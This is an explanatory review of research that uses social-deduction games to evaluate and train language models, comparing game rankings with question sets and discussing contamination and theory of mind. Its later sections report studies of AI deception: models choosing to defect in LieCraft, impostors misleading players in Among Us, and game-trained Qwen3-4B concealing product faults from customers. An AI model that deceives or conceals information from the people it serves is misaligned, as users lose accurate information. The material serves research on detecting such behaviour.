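SocialGym's hidden-role ranking has a reliability of 0.94. If it measured the same thing as a perfectly reliable question set, the two should correlate at about 0.97. A correlation well below that suggests they measure partly different things, as long as the comparison includes enough models.

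### Eight models on questions, games and cognitive tests

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, compared eight freely available models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Falcon 3 families. Their question sets were MMLU and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Their games came from clembench:

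- Taboo
- three variants of Wordle, in which a player guesses a hidden word from feedback
- Reference Game, in which one player describes a grid so that another can pick it out of three
- Image Game, in which one player describes a grid for another to draw
- Private/Shared, in which a customer fills in a form with a service agent and has to keep track of what the agent already knows

None of these is a social-deduction game, because nobody has a secret role and nobody votes. The results are about conversation games in general.

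Momentè and colleagues conclude that games distinguish models better than question sets do. Llama 3.3 70B outscored Llama 3.1 8B by much more in Private/Shared, Image Game and Reference Game than on MMLU and BBH. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which are similar in size, had nearly equal scores on the question sets but very different scores in several games.

The measure of separation is the ratio of two models' scores, which makes gaps between low scores look large. Scores of 5% and 15% give a ratio of 3, while scores of 60% and 80% give a ratio of only 1.33, although the second gap is twice as many points. Some of these games were so hard that scores were close to zero, and for plain Wordle the ratio was undefined. Game scores in clembench also fall when a model breaks the rules, so part of the gap may come from differences in how well models follow instructions. The games did spread the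 models out more, but a wide spread separates models reliably only if it is large compared with the noise.

The researchers then gave the models short tests of single abilities and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation. With eight models there are 28 pairs. If $P$ pairs are in the same order on both tests and $Q$ are in the opposite order, the correlation without ties is

$$\tau=\frac{P-Q}{28}$$

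MMLU and the test of logical reasoning have a correlation of 0.93, which means they order only one pair of models differently. The table shows three of the other tests, with an asterisk marking correlations significant at the 5% level. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe and want.

| Test | MMLU | BBH | Reference Game | Private/Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional intelligence | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.62* | 0.98* |
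| Theory of mind | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Instruction following | 0.64* | 0.57 | 0.62* | 0.69* |

Momentè and colleagues found that emotional intelligence and working memory are each significantly correlated with both games but with neither question set. They take this as a sign that games draw more than question sets do on social skills and on executive functions, the mental processes that control thought and behaviour. But a difference as large as that between 0.43 and 0.62 requires only about three of the 28 pairs of models to be ranked differently. For working memory, the gap between MMLU (0.50) and Private/Shared (0.62) is even smaller.

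Theory of mind only partly fits the conclusion. It correlates significantly with a Wordle variant in which another player comments on the guesses (0.69). But its correlation with Private/Shared, the game explicitly about what someone else knows, is about the same as its correlation with the question sets.

The 0.98 correlation is also hard to attribute to social skill. The emotional-intelligence test has models rate how strongly a character in a short dialogue feels each of four emotions, while the game is about filling in a form. A demand common to both, such as answering in a strict format, could produce the same correlation, and instruction following correlates with the games at 0.62 to 0.76. Momentè and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative.

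### SocialGym against six question sets

SocialGym provides a more direct comparison because six of its games have hidden roles. He and colleagues correlated their ten models' ratings with the models' scores on six outside tests. MMLU-Pro and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) cover general knowledge and reasoning. ToMBench and FANToM use multiple-choice questions to test theory of mind. PrivacyLens and ConfAIde test whether a model recognises that it shouldn't pass on private information.

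| SocialGym rating | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | ToMBench | FANToM | PrivacyLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role games | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Simple strategic choices | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Bargaining and trading | −0.05 | −0.09 | about 0 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

In the hidden-role row, the ratings correlate strongly with the general tests and a little more strongly with the theory-of-mind tests. This pattern would be expected if the games tested both general reasoning and some social ability.

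General and social tests overlap too, however. In the scores that He and colleagues publish for each model, MMLU-Pro and ToMBench correlate with each other at 0.83. A partial correlation removes this overlap. If $H$ is the hidden-role rating, $T$ the theory-of-mind score and $M$ the MMLU-Pro score, it is

$$r_{HT\cdot M}=\frac{r_{HT}-r_{HM}\,r_{TM}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HM}^2)(1-r_{TM}^2)}}$$

With MMLU-Pro held constant, the correlation with the hidden-role rating is about 0.71 for ToMBench and about 0.83 for FANToM. With ToMBench held constant, MMLU-Pro's correlation with that rating falls from 0.81 to about 0.24. Among these ten models, then, theory-of-mind scores help predict which models do well in hidden-role games even after controlling for general knowledge. This is the best evidence in the comparison that the games measure something social, although with so few models the 0.71 could plausibly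 be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

Noise alone probably doesn't explain the near-zero correlations for bargaining and trading, because this ranking, with a reliability of 0.68, could still reach a correlation of about 0.82 with a perfectly measured ability. But the near-zero correlations don't show that the games measure a separate social skill.

In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split ten tokens, and if one rejects a split, neither gets any. Whoever has more tokens at the end wins. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games. GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76% of its games. Accepting three tokens instead of none makes sense for a player trying to collect as many as possible, but it puts a player trying to finish ahead at a disadvantage, because the opponent gets seven. The rating therefore depends heavily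 on how a model interprets its goal, which neither MMLU-Pro nor a theory-of-mind test measures.

### Keeping a secret and winning

He and colleagues also compared models' results on the outside tests with how well the models kept secrets. For Chameleon, they counted how often a model's Citizens gave clues that didn't contain the secret word. For Spyfall, they counted how often the players who knew the location avoided naming it.

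| Secret keeping in | FANToM | PrivacyLens | MMLU-Pro and GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon clues | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.34 to 0.51 |
| Spyfall conversation | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.51 |
| All hidden-role games, graded by a model judge | 0.67 | 0.77 | about 0.10 |

Social and general tests differ more clearly in how well they predict which models keep a secret than in how well they predict which models win. PrivacyLens hardly predicts which models win hidden-role games (0.32), but it does predict which ones keep a secret.

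The Chameleon measure covers only the clue stage, where five of the ten models never gave the word and so tie for first. The correlation of 0.85 mostly reflects whether a model makes the crude mistake of giving the word in its clue. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o have perfect scores on this measure, yet they named the word in most of their discussions. Including the discussion would probably have weakened the agreement with FANToM, on which these two models did best.

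ConfAIde initially contradicted the pattern, with correlations of −0.32, 0.09 and −0.56 for the three measures. Its scoring counts a response as a leak whenever it names the person whose secret is at stake. Two Gemma models often used the name while explaining how their suggested reply would protect that person. When He and colleagues scored only the suggested reply, the correlations rose to 0.37, 0.73 and 0.19. They made this correction after seeing the result, but the reason for it is sound. Comparison with the games helped reveal the scoring problem, which shows that a question set with an answer key can also measure the wrong thing.

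### How little ten models can settle

A correlation between two rankings of ten models has a wide margin of error. The usual approximation transforms the correlation $r$ so that its error is roughly normal:

$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad SE(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r=0.8$ and $n=10$, $z$ is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.38, which converts back to a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95 for the correlation. The true relationship could therefore be modest, and the interval ends just short of the 0.97 expected if both tests measured the same thing. Ten models are too few to establish that 0.90 for ToMBench is really higher than 0.81 for MMLU-Pro. With 40 models, the interval would be about 0.65 to 0.89.

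The wide range of model strengths, which raises SocialGym's reliability figures, also inflates this agreement. Without the top two models and the four smallest, the remaining four, in order of hidden-role rating, are Gemma3-27B, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-32B. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B moves from last to first and the others keep their order, which gives a correlation of −0.2. Four models are far too few for an estimate, but they show that the 0.81 comes mainly from large differences in strength. Someone choosing between two models of similar strength can't assume that the one that does better on MMLU-Pro is also better at Werewolf.

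Results from models in the same family aren't independent. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B rank third and fourth on MMLU-Pro but sixth and seventh in hidden-role games, while two Gemma models and GPT-4o-mini each rank two places higher in the games. Much of the disagreement between the rankings could therefore come from how one company trains its Qwen models.

A comparison of stronger models shows less agreement. In *LivingArena* (2026), models write test questions to expose one another's weaknesses. Its ranking correlates at 0.31 with MMLU-Pro on six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Four of the six score between 91.5% and 94.2% on MMLU-Pro, so small differences in accuracy decide much of the order. With only six models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with either strong disagreement or strong agreement.

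*Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025) tests models in challenges modelled on the television series *Squid Game*. It reports a correlation of 0.37 between models' results in these challenges and their results on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers to their own prompts. The study suggests that static and dynamic tests may measure largely separate abilities.

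In *League of LLMs* (2025), models evaluate one another in mathematics and programming, and the resulting rankings correlate with established tests of those subjects at 0.71 to 0.93. This suggests that having models test each other doesn't change the rankings much when the subject is the same.

### A game in place of cultural questions

*Multicultural Spyfall* (Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) replaces a question set about local culture with a game. In its version of Spyfall, four players know a secret place or dish and one spy doesn't, and everyone sees a list of 30 possibilities. The games are in English, Indonesian, Chinese or Egyptian Arabic. Some use ordinary locations such as a hospital, and others use landmarks or food from Indonesia, China or Egypt. Six models played 9,000 games, 600 for each pair of models.

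Five of the models also appear on Chatbot Arena, and both rankings put them in the same order. Two random orders of five models would match only once in 120 times, but most of this order was predictable because the models range from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Llama 3.1 8B. Third and fourth place are the least certain, with Qwen3-30B at 1016 points and Gemma3-12B at 1003. The two swapped places in four of the ten combinations of language and topic, and Qwen3-30B won fewer than 47% of its games against Gemma3-12B, so an exact match needed a little luck.

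Local topics made the game much harder for the spies. The table shows how often a spy's guess was right.

| Language | Ordinary locations | Local landmarks | Local food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 67% | 50% | 41% |
| Chinese | 64% | 55% | 52% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 60% | 34% | 24% |

The ratings barely show this decline because they compare models with each other, so they can stay the same even when every model gets worse. As the spy in the Egyptian Arabic games, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 49% of games by guessing correctly when the topic was ordinary locations, but only 25% when it was local food. Playing against the spy, it won 34% of games through the spy's wrong guess when the topic was locations and 60% when it was food. These gains offset its losses as the spy because its opponents didn't know Egyptian food either.

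The game also tests suspicion less than its rules suggest, because a typical game was a quiz in which other models supplied the clues. About 69% of games ended with the spy's guess, usually at the first opportunity, and only 12% ended with a vote. The other 19% ended because a model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, replied in the wrong format.

The players' clues could be wrong. The Indonesian drink *loloh cemcem* was sometimes mistaken for *martabak*, a pancake-like street food. Wibowo and colleagues found that some weaker players didn't know the drink and described it as if it were fried, which led the spy to guess wrong. A direct question about the drink would have shown which models knew it.

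Although the prompt required Egyptian Arabic, four of the six models in the game mostly wrote Modern Standard Arabic or other varieties. A multiple-choice test would miss this because it doesn't require models to write in the dialect.

### Two truths and one lie

*Beyond Static Truthfulness Benchmarks*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, applies the same idea to truthfulness with a tournament. One model writes two true statements and a lie, another has to pick out the lie, and then they switch roles. The results of all pairings give each model a LieScore, which measures how hard its lies are to detect, and a DetectScore, which measures how reliably it detects other models' lies.

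Separate scores are an advantage over a single rating, and the chance level is easy to state, since a random guess finds the lie one time in three. But a lie can be hard to detect just because it concerns an obscure fact, so the LieScore partly measures which topics a model chooses. A model can also make a mistake in a statement meant to be true, which leaves two false statements and no fair answer. The paper describes its experiments, with several open models, as preliminary, so it is more a proposal for a benchmark than evidence about how models rank.

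This game also has no conversation. The detector reads three finished statements and makes one choice. If someone saved the statements and gave them to every new model, the detection half would become a fixed question set.

### Questions taken from recorded games

Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Survival*, built such a set from people's play. Their source is *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf show, with more than 80 games and 48 players. For the multiple-choice part, they proceeded as follows:

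1. Annotators marked decisive moments involving the best player on the winning side.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro received what was public at that moment and wrote a question from that player's point of view.
3. The correct option came from what the player said or did next, reworded as a short description of the decision.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote plausible wrong options. Some assumed different roles or left out an important clue, and others followed a common error, such as trusting a player for being friendly.
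5. People checked the options.

Each question has nine options, so random guessing would score 11%. The questions cover working out roles, choosing a strategy, dealing with deception, persuading others and weighing alternatives. There are two further tasks. In one, the model votes, and its vote counts as right if it matches the best player's. In the other, it names the players it thinks are on the other side.

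| Model | Multiple-choice questions | Matching votes | Naming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 73% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 64% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-5-nano | 32% | 36% | 50% |

The main advantage of fixed questions over live games is that they are repeatable. Every model gets the same situation, and the transcript comes from experienced human players. When Song and colleagues ran the questions five times, most models' averages varied by no more than two percentage points. That variation reflects only the randomness in a model's replies, and a different selection of games could change the scores by more.

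Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead on the multiple-choice questions is doubtful because it helped write them. It is likely to reject wrong options that it generated, whereas another model has to work out why they are wrong. It has no such advantage on the other two tasks, where it finished second and fifth of the 15 models.

The answer key is also less reliable than a mathematics test's. It records what one successful player did, but another option might have worked as well, and a side can win despite a bad decision. The last column, naming opponents, has the most reliable key because the opponents' identities are a matter of fact. DeepSeek-R1 ranked second on the multiple-choice questions but twelfth at naming opponents. Across all 15 models, the two rankings correlate at about 0.57, although both come from the same recorded games.

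The format leaves out interaction. A model that picks "challenge Player 7's claim" doesn't have to write the challenge, and Player 7 can't answer it. The model can also infer from being asked a question that the moment is important, which a player in a real game has to notice unaided. The show is on YouTube and Bilibili, and its host explains each game afterwards, so the solutions could end up in training data.

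Live games can rank models differently from fixed questions. In Foaster's Werewolf tournament, GPT-5 won 97% of its games and Gemini 2.5 Pro won 63%, but Gemini scored 12 points higher than GPT-5 on the multiple-choice questions. Gemini helped write the questions, which may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that GPT-5 did well in the tournament by misleading the same opponents over several in-game days, which a single question can't test.

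### What question sets still do better

A question set can show that all models are bad at something. If the best model answers 24% of questions about Egyptian food correctly, that score is meaningful by itself and can still be compared with next year's scores. A game rating shows the same weakness only when combined with another measure, such as the spies' guessing accuracy.

Question sets also make it easier to isolate a cause. Song and colleagues rewrote every player's speech as a neutral summary, left the evidence and the correct answers unchanged, and ran the questions again. Gemini 2.5 Flash's combined score for voting and naming opponents rose by about 7%, which suggests that persuasive wording had been misleading it. Its multiple-choice score fell by about 5%, perhaps because the summaries left out useful hints in how the players spoke. In a live game, the players would have reacted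 to the neutral wording, and the games would have stopped being comparable after a turn or two.

Question sets also cover more subjects. MMLU has questions on 57 subjects, and a tester can report the score for each one separately. A game of Spyfall is about one location, and a player can win knowing little about that location if the others know even less. A question set tests factual knowledge, mathematics or the reading of a fixed text more directly. A game is worth the extra effort when the ability being tested involves other players' reactions, such as giving a clue that one listener understands and another doesn't.

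## What a win does and does not show

A model that wins a social-deduction game has beaten particular opponents under particular rules. People often go further and conclude that the model has general social skill, can't have memorised the test, tends to deceive, or understands other minds.

### General social skill

If wins reflect general social skill, a model that gets better at some games should also get better at others. In a follow-up to SocialGym, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3 models on Werewolves, Undercover and Insider, and kept Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon for the test. The training had two stages:

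1. The model learned to imitate the moves of stronger models in 292 games that those models had won.
2. The model then improved through reinforcement learning, which makes moves that led to a reward more likely. It filled one seat, frozen copies from the first stage played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side. The program dealt the same roles and seats eight times and reinforced the model's moves in the games that went better than the average of the eight. Apart from a penalty for unreadable replies, the reward depended only on who won.

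The main run took 180 rounds of 288 games, or nearly 52,000 games. The table shows win rates against Gemma-3-27B.

| Model | Three training games | Three other games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 81% | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 33% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 81% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64% | 56% |

The trained Qwen3-1.7B would rank 16 points ahead of GPT-5-mini on a leaderboard made up of the three games it was trained on, but it is 19 points behind on the other three games.

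For both Qwen models, about a third of the improvement carried over to the other games. For Qwen3-4B, that share is probably too high, because He and colleagues report the main run at the point where its results on the other games were best. A second run also reached 81% on the training games but only 38% on the others at the same point. Ten more runs, with half as many games per round and a fixed stopping point, averaged 46% on the other games. The typical gain over the untrained model's 39% is therefore closer to 7 points than to the main run's 16.

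The gains also depended on the opponent. The next table shows, for all six games, what reinforcement learning added for Qwen3-4B after the imitation stage. Qwen3.8-27B was not used in the training.

| Side and opponent | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority side, against Gemma-3-27B | 44% | 61% |
| Majority side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 41% | 57% |
| Minority side, against Gemma-3-27B | 52% | 74% |
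| Minority side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 38% |

The model's learned skill at finding hidden players worked about equally well against an unfamiliar opponent, but its learned skill at hiding worked only on Gemma-3-27B.

Some of the wins also came from behaviour that few people would call socially skilled. In one game of Werewolves, the trained model's Seer said that two players were pushing to target a villager called Shirley, and that it was leaning towards voting for them. The other three villagers repeated this almost word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four voted out one of the two suspects, a Werewolf, and the village won. The team had coordinated its votes, but three members had shown no reasoning of their own. Song and colleagues make a similar point about Werewolves, who can stay hidden by echoing the villagers while contributing little.

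In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had less success when they rewarded models only for winning. In Werewolf, the trained player's average reward peaked at about 0.88 (where 1 means winning every game) and then fell to 0.38. They had better results when they rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for naming each player's side from a transcript of Avalon, a relative of Resistance, which raised its accuracy from about 55% to 78%. A game's result depends on a player's speeches, teammates and luck as well as how well it reads the others, so it is a noisy measure of any one skill. This is as much a problem for a benchmark as for training. He and colleagues may have done better with the same kind of reward because their model had already learned to play passably by imitation before reinforcement learning began.

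Developers may also train on such games for unrelated reasons. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, turned Who is the Spy into a training method called SpyRL. Several players summarise the same document, but one, the spy, receives a copy with passages masked. The players read all the summaries and vote on who had the incomplete copy. A correct vote earns a reward, and a summary that attracts suspicion reduces its writer's reward. Because the program has a record of who the spy is, it can reward good summaries without a human or an outside model as judge.

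The method also works for stories and mathematics problems. With Qwen3-8B, SpyRL reached win rates of 75% for summaries and 77% for creative writing, and it improved results on seven mathematics benchmarks by about 6%. The training is meant to improve writing and reasoning, but the model also practises spotting the odd one out and avoiding suspicion. That practice might well make it better at word-description games, and nobody could tell from its win rate in those games that it had practised.

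Once developers train a model on a game, a high win rate shows mainly that the model is good at that game. To support a broader claim, testers need games and opponents that the model hasn't trained on, and they can choose these reliably only if developers disclose their training games. More training on some games can even lower a model's win rate on others. With 60 more rounds of training, Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 81% to 86% on the training games and fell from 54% to 45% on the others.

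### What a model can memorise

A model can have learned useful things about a game before it is tested, so contamination can affect games even though no single move has an answer key. The remedy depends on what the model has learned.

Stock words, such as published word pairs, are the closest these games come to a leaked answer. Lupu and colleagues guard against this in Decrypto with a list of 680 keywords, from which each game draws four. That allows more than 8.8 billion combinations, but the protection is weaker than this number suggests, because a model could learn good hints for each word separately, and an opponent that knows the list has far fewer candidates for each hidden keyword. Testers can guard against leaks more reliably by supplying their own keywords, which Decrypto also allows. In Who is the Spy, they can write new pairs for each evaluation and keep them private until it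 is over.

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) argue in *LieCraft* that some familiar games have so many strategy guides online that a model may have memorised high-level strategies for them. A win in such a game is weaker evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar situation. Using memorised strategies isn't cheating, because people read strategy guides too, and the guides contain plans rather than answers, which a player still has to apply to the game at hand. In the playbook experiment, one text raised the Werewolves' win rate from 37% to 67%, which suggests how much such advice can matter.

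Rewording a game doesn't stop a model from using memorised strategy, so Olson and colleagues invented their own game with new rules. Its missions, sabotage and votes still resemble those of Resistance, so some general strategy advice for that game would carry over.

Records of past games are also becoming easier to find. *MINDGAMES* includes 29,571 games, which its organisers offer partly for training agents. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) adds a public set of Mafia games between models and draws on an existing set of games between people.

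The imitation stage of He and colleagues' experiment indicates what a model can learn from such records. Copying moves from 292 won games raised Qwen3-4B's win rate from 33% to 57% on the same three games, but only from 39% to 40% on the other three. Part of the gain came from basics such as speaking coherently. Still, a tester who used only the familiar games would have seen a large improvement that hardly extended to the others. Keeping new records private slows this kind of learning, but testers need unfamiliar games to see how much of it has already happened.

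### A tendency to deceive

Winning as a spy or a Werewolf may require the ability to mislead others and the willingness to do so when the rules call for it. Neither is the same as a tendency to deceive outside the game.

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) define lying as intentionally saying something false, and deception as any statement or action meant to mislead others for advantage. A player who changes the subject to something true can therefore deceive without lying. In their text version of the video game Among Us, five crewmates do tasks on a spaceship while two impostors try to kill them without getting caught. Players also meet to discuss their suspicions and vote. The prompt gives only the rules, with no examples of deception, but the impostors still found ways to mislead. One impostor, played by Llama 3.3 70B, planned to cast suspicion on other players by commenting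 on their movements.

Over 2,054 games, 18 models each received a Deception Elo for their results as impostors and a Detection Elo for their results as crewmates. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning rated much higher than the others as impostors, but not as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the leading models are improving more at deceiving than at detecting deception.

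The Deception Elo counts every impostor win, and an impostor can win without misleading anyone, for example by lasting until the time limit. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, checked this in another benchmark based on Among Us, with 21 models and more than 8,700 games. Players reported their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting, so the benchmark could measure detection and deception separately from who won. Crewmates' ratings correlated at 0.81 with their detection skill. Impostors' ratings correlated at only 0.22 with their deception skill, and at 0.47 with how well they survived.

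With about 20 models, the true value behind the 0.22 could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.60, but it is very probably lower than the value for detection. Mirakhor also found that larger open models detected impostors better but didn't deceive better, which is roughly the opposite of the pattern in the Elo ratings. The two studies compare different groups of models, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Even so, a high Deception Elo isn't good evidence that a model deceives well.

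A model's willingness to lie depends partly on the prompt. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) uses a game about electing a hidden leader, and the instructions begin "PLAY THIS GAME RUTHLESSLY TO WIN", so a model that lies in the game is following instructions.

Several teams in *MINDGAMES* reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright as Mafia, which the organisers attribute to training that rewards truthfulness. Suppose a model wins 60% of games when it lies and 20% when it refuses to, and it refuses half the time. It wins 40% of its games overall, the same as a less skilled liar that lies in every game and wins 40% of them. A tester who saw only the win rates would think the two models equally skilled at lying.

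The teams' reports don't show how much agents' reluctance to bluff hurts their play. One team's agents won between 88% and 96% of their games as Mafia, so reluctance can't have held them back much against those opponents. Testers could measure the effect by replaying the same games and telling the agents in the prompt that bluffing is allowed and that all players know this.

LieCraft tests willingness more directly because players choose their own side. Before each of three missions, five players secretly decide whether to be a Cooperator or a Defector. Cooperators score by helping the mission and by correctly accusing Defectors. Defectors score by harming the mission and get a bonus if they do enough damage without being caught. The same rules are used with ten stories, such as a fantasy quest, a financial crisis or a hospital allocating treatment. Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000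 games with 12 models. The table shows how often five of the models chose to be a Defector.

| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance | Policing | All ten stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 10% | 1% | 14% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88% | 17% | 5% | 13% | 22% |
| Gemma3-27B | 15% | 85% | 0% | 88% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 87% | 77% | 78% | 80% |

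A test with only the fantasy story would have made Qwen2.5 look far more inclined to deceive than Gemma3-27B, and one with only the policing story would have shown the reverse. Olson and colleagues relate this to the "magic circle", an idea from game studies that players suspend ordinary social rules inside a game. That would explain the behaviour of Qwen2.5 but not that of Gemma3-27B, which defected much more often in some of the realistic stories.

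Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models are willing to act unethically. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evidence comes almost entirely from the fantasy story and a crime story with reversed roles, in which the Defectors side with undercover police. In the other eight stories, the model defected at most 2% of the time. The scoring also makes the choice to defect or cooperate harder to interpret, because the designers set the rewards so that Defectors can expect more points. A model may defect to win, or cooperate because it hasn't calculated the odds.

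However, the models' willingness to defect clearly did not match their skill. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely defected, but it won nearly half of the games in which it did and had the highest skill rating. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected most often and had the second-lowest rating. Olson and colleagues also tested versions of the open models that had been altered to stop them refusing requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often than the originals, but the altered models were generally worse at achieving their goals.

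A LieCraft mission set in a hospital is still a game with points, so it is only weak evidence of how a model behaves outside games. He et al. looked for effects outside games with AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling. They ran 290 dialogues with Qwen3-4B at each stage of its game training, with another model playing the customer.

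| Stage of training | Truthful | Conceals or equivocates | States something false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| After imitation | 26% | 27% | 47% |
| After 180 rounds | 21% | 39% | 40% |
| After 240 rounds | 24% | 45% | 31% |

Reinforcement learning on the games made outright falsehoods rarer, but the model concealed information instead, and the share of truthful answers hardly changed. The same shift happened within the games, where after 180 rounds the minority side told fewer provable lies but accused players it knew to be innocent in 34% of its speeches, up from 22%. These accusations would still count as deception in WOLF, which includes misdirection in that category. The parallel suggests that habits from games can carry over into other conversations, though the evidence comes from one small model.

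Deception in the game and prompted dishonesty elsewhere may also share a mechanism inside the models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on examples where the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The probes then identified impostors' statements in Among Us with high accuracy. But in both cases the model was playing an assigned role, so the result doesn't show how it behaves when nobody has asked it to deceive.

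### Theory of mind

Predicting what another player will do and using that prediction are separate skills. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays rock. Common open models could soon predict that the opponent would play rock again, so they would have got full marks on a question about its next move. Yet over 100 rounds they chose each of the three moves about equally often instead of sticking with paper.

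A model can also win without considering what anyone else thinks. Lupu and colleagues designed Decrypto to need little besides word associations and reasoning about what the other players know. It involves no mathematics, map or long transcript, so these can't explain a poor result. As a baseline, they paired two programs that aren't language models. One gives hints by picking one of the 16 words most similar to the keyword, according to a table of word vectors, and the other matches each hint to the closest keyword. This pair did better than every team of language models tested, although neither program reasons about beliefs.

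The baseline wins because both partners follow the same procedure, and it fails when the partner is a person. Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which pairs of people played against Llama 3.1 70B, then replayed the human hints with a different guesser. Two misread codes end a game, so the worst possible total across the ten games is 20 misread codes.

| Guesser | Games won | Misread codes in ten games |
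|---|---|---|
| Person (original games) | 40% | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 17% | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7% | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 17.3 |
| Either word-vector baseline | 0% | 20 |

People did best, but ten games are a small sample, and the replay favours people. In the original games, the hint-giver could see a partner's mistakes and adjust the next hints. In the replay, the model received those same hints, which were adjusted to the person's mistakes rather than the model's. In the ICML 2026 version of the paper, Lupu and colleagues again report that models lag behind people and simple baselines on key measures. The models in the table are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

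Decrypto also allows direct tests of theory of mind. In one, the model gives its hints and then predicts what the opponent, who can't see the keywords, will guess. All the models except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that the opponent would guess the code correctly on nearly every turn, although the opponent did so about 52% of the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when the opponent has no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. Reminding the models in the prompt that the opponent didn't know the keywords made no difference.

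In this test, a model can be right about 52% of the time by always predicting that the opponent will guess the correct code. Llama 3.1 70B, the only model to point out that on the first turn the opponent could only guess, predicted correctly less often than the others. Ranking the models by accuracy would have rewarded the ones that ignored the opponent's point of view.

Another test adapts an experiment in which children find pencils in a sweet box and then have to say what they had thought was inside. Here the model first guesses the keywords wrongly. In a separate prompt that reveals the keywords, it has to say what it would have guessed without knowing them. Most models passed a lenient version, which accepts any answer other than the real keywords, but none got above 10% on a strict version, which requires exactly the model's original wrong guess.

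The strict version also tests whether a model gives the same answer twice, since it has no access to its first guess. Lupu and colleagues compare the models' gaps to those of children under five, which seems too strong given how many passed the lenient version. The failure to consider what the opponent knows is better evidence of a weakness, because a player who expects the opponent to crack the code should have given different hints.

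### Playing with people

Most of these results come from models playing other models. The experiments by He and colleagues had no human players, and *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) left them out for lack of time and money. Zhang and colleagues report that people rated their trained agents as more strategic, persuasive and socially useful, but judging an agent's play is different from having to decide whether to trust it.

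A few studies include human players. In *CaM-Wolf* (2026), 16 volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with four AI agents. The CaM-Wolf agent, built specifically for the game, won more often than the other agents and received the fewest votes from people. Each game had only one person, so the agents' wins depended largely on how they dealt with one another. The votes from people are more relevant to how the agents fare with humans, but six of the 16 volunteers had never played before and may have been easier to fool.

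*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) describes a stricter set-up for Avalon, with three people and three AI agents in each game. The researchers didn't tell the participants about the agents and ran two games at once so that six people were in the room. Some participants still noticed that they weren't talking only to people. All the agents played on the good side, so the study can't show how well they deceive.

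Training on games can make a model sound less human, so it matters whether its play is still recognisable. A model judge rated the believability of Qwen3-4B's play 6.5 out of 10 after the imitation stage and 5.5 after 120 rounds of reinforcement learning. The score fell mainly because Qwen3-4B had started copying other players' speeches. Four villagers who give the same speech can beat Gemma-3-27B, but a human player would probably find them odd.

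Decrypto comes closest to directly comparing how models rank when they play with other models and when they play with people. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest of the four language models in the main tournament. But when it had to interpret hints from people, it won none of its games and did worse than both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. This result again comes from only ten sets of human hints.
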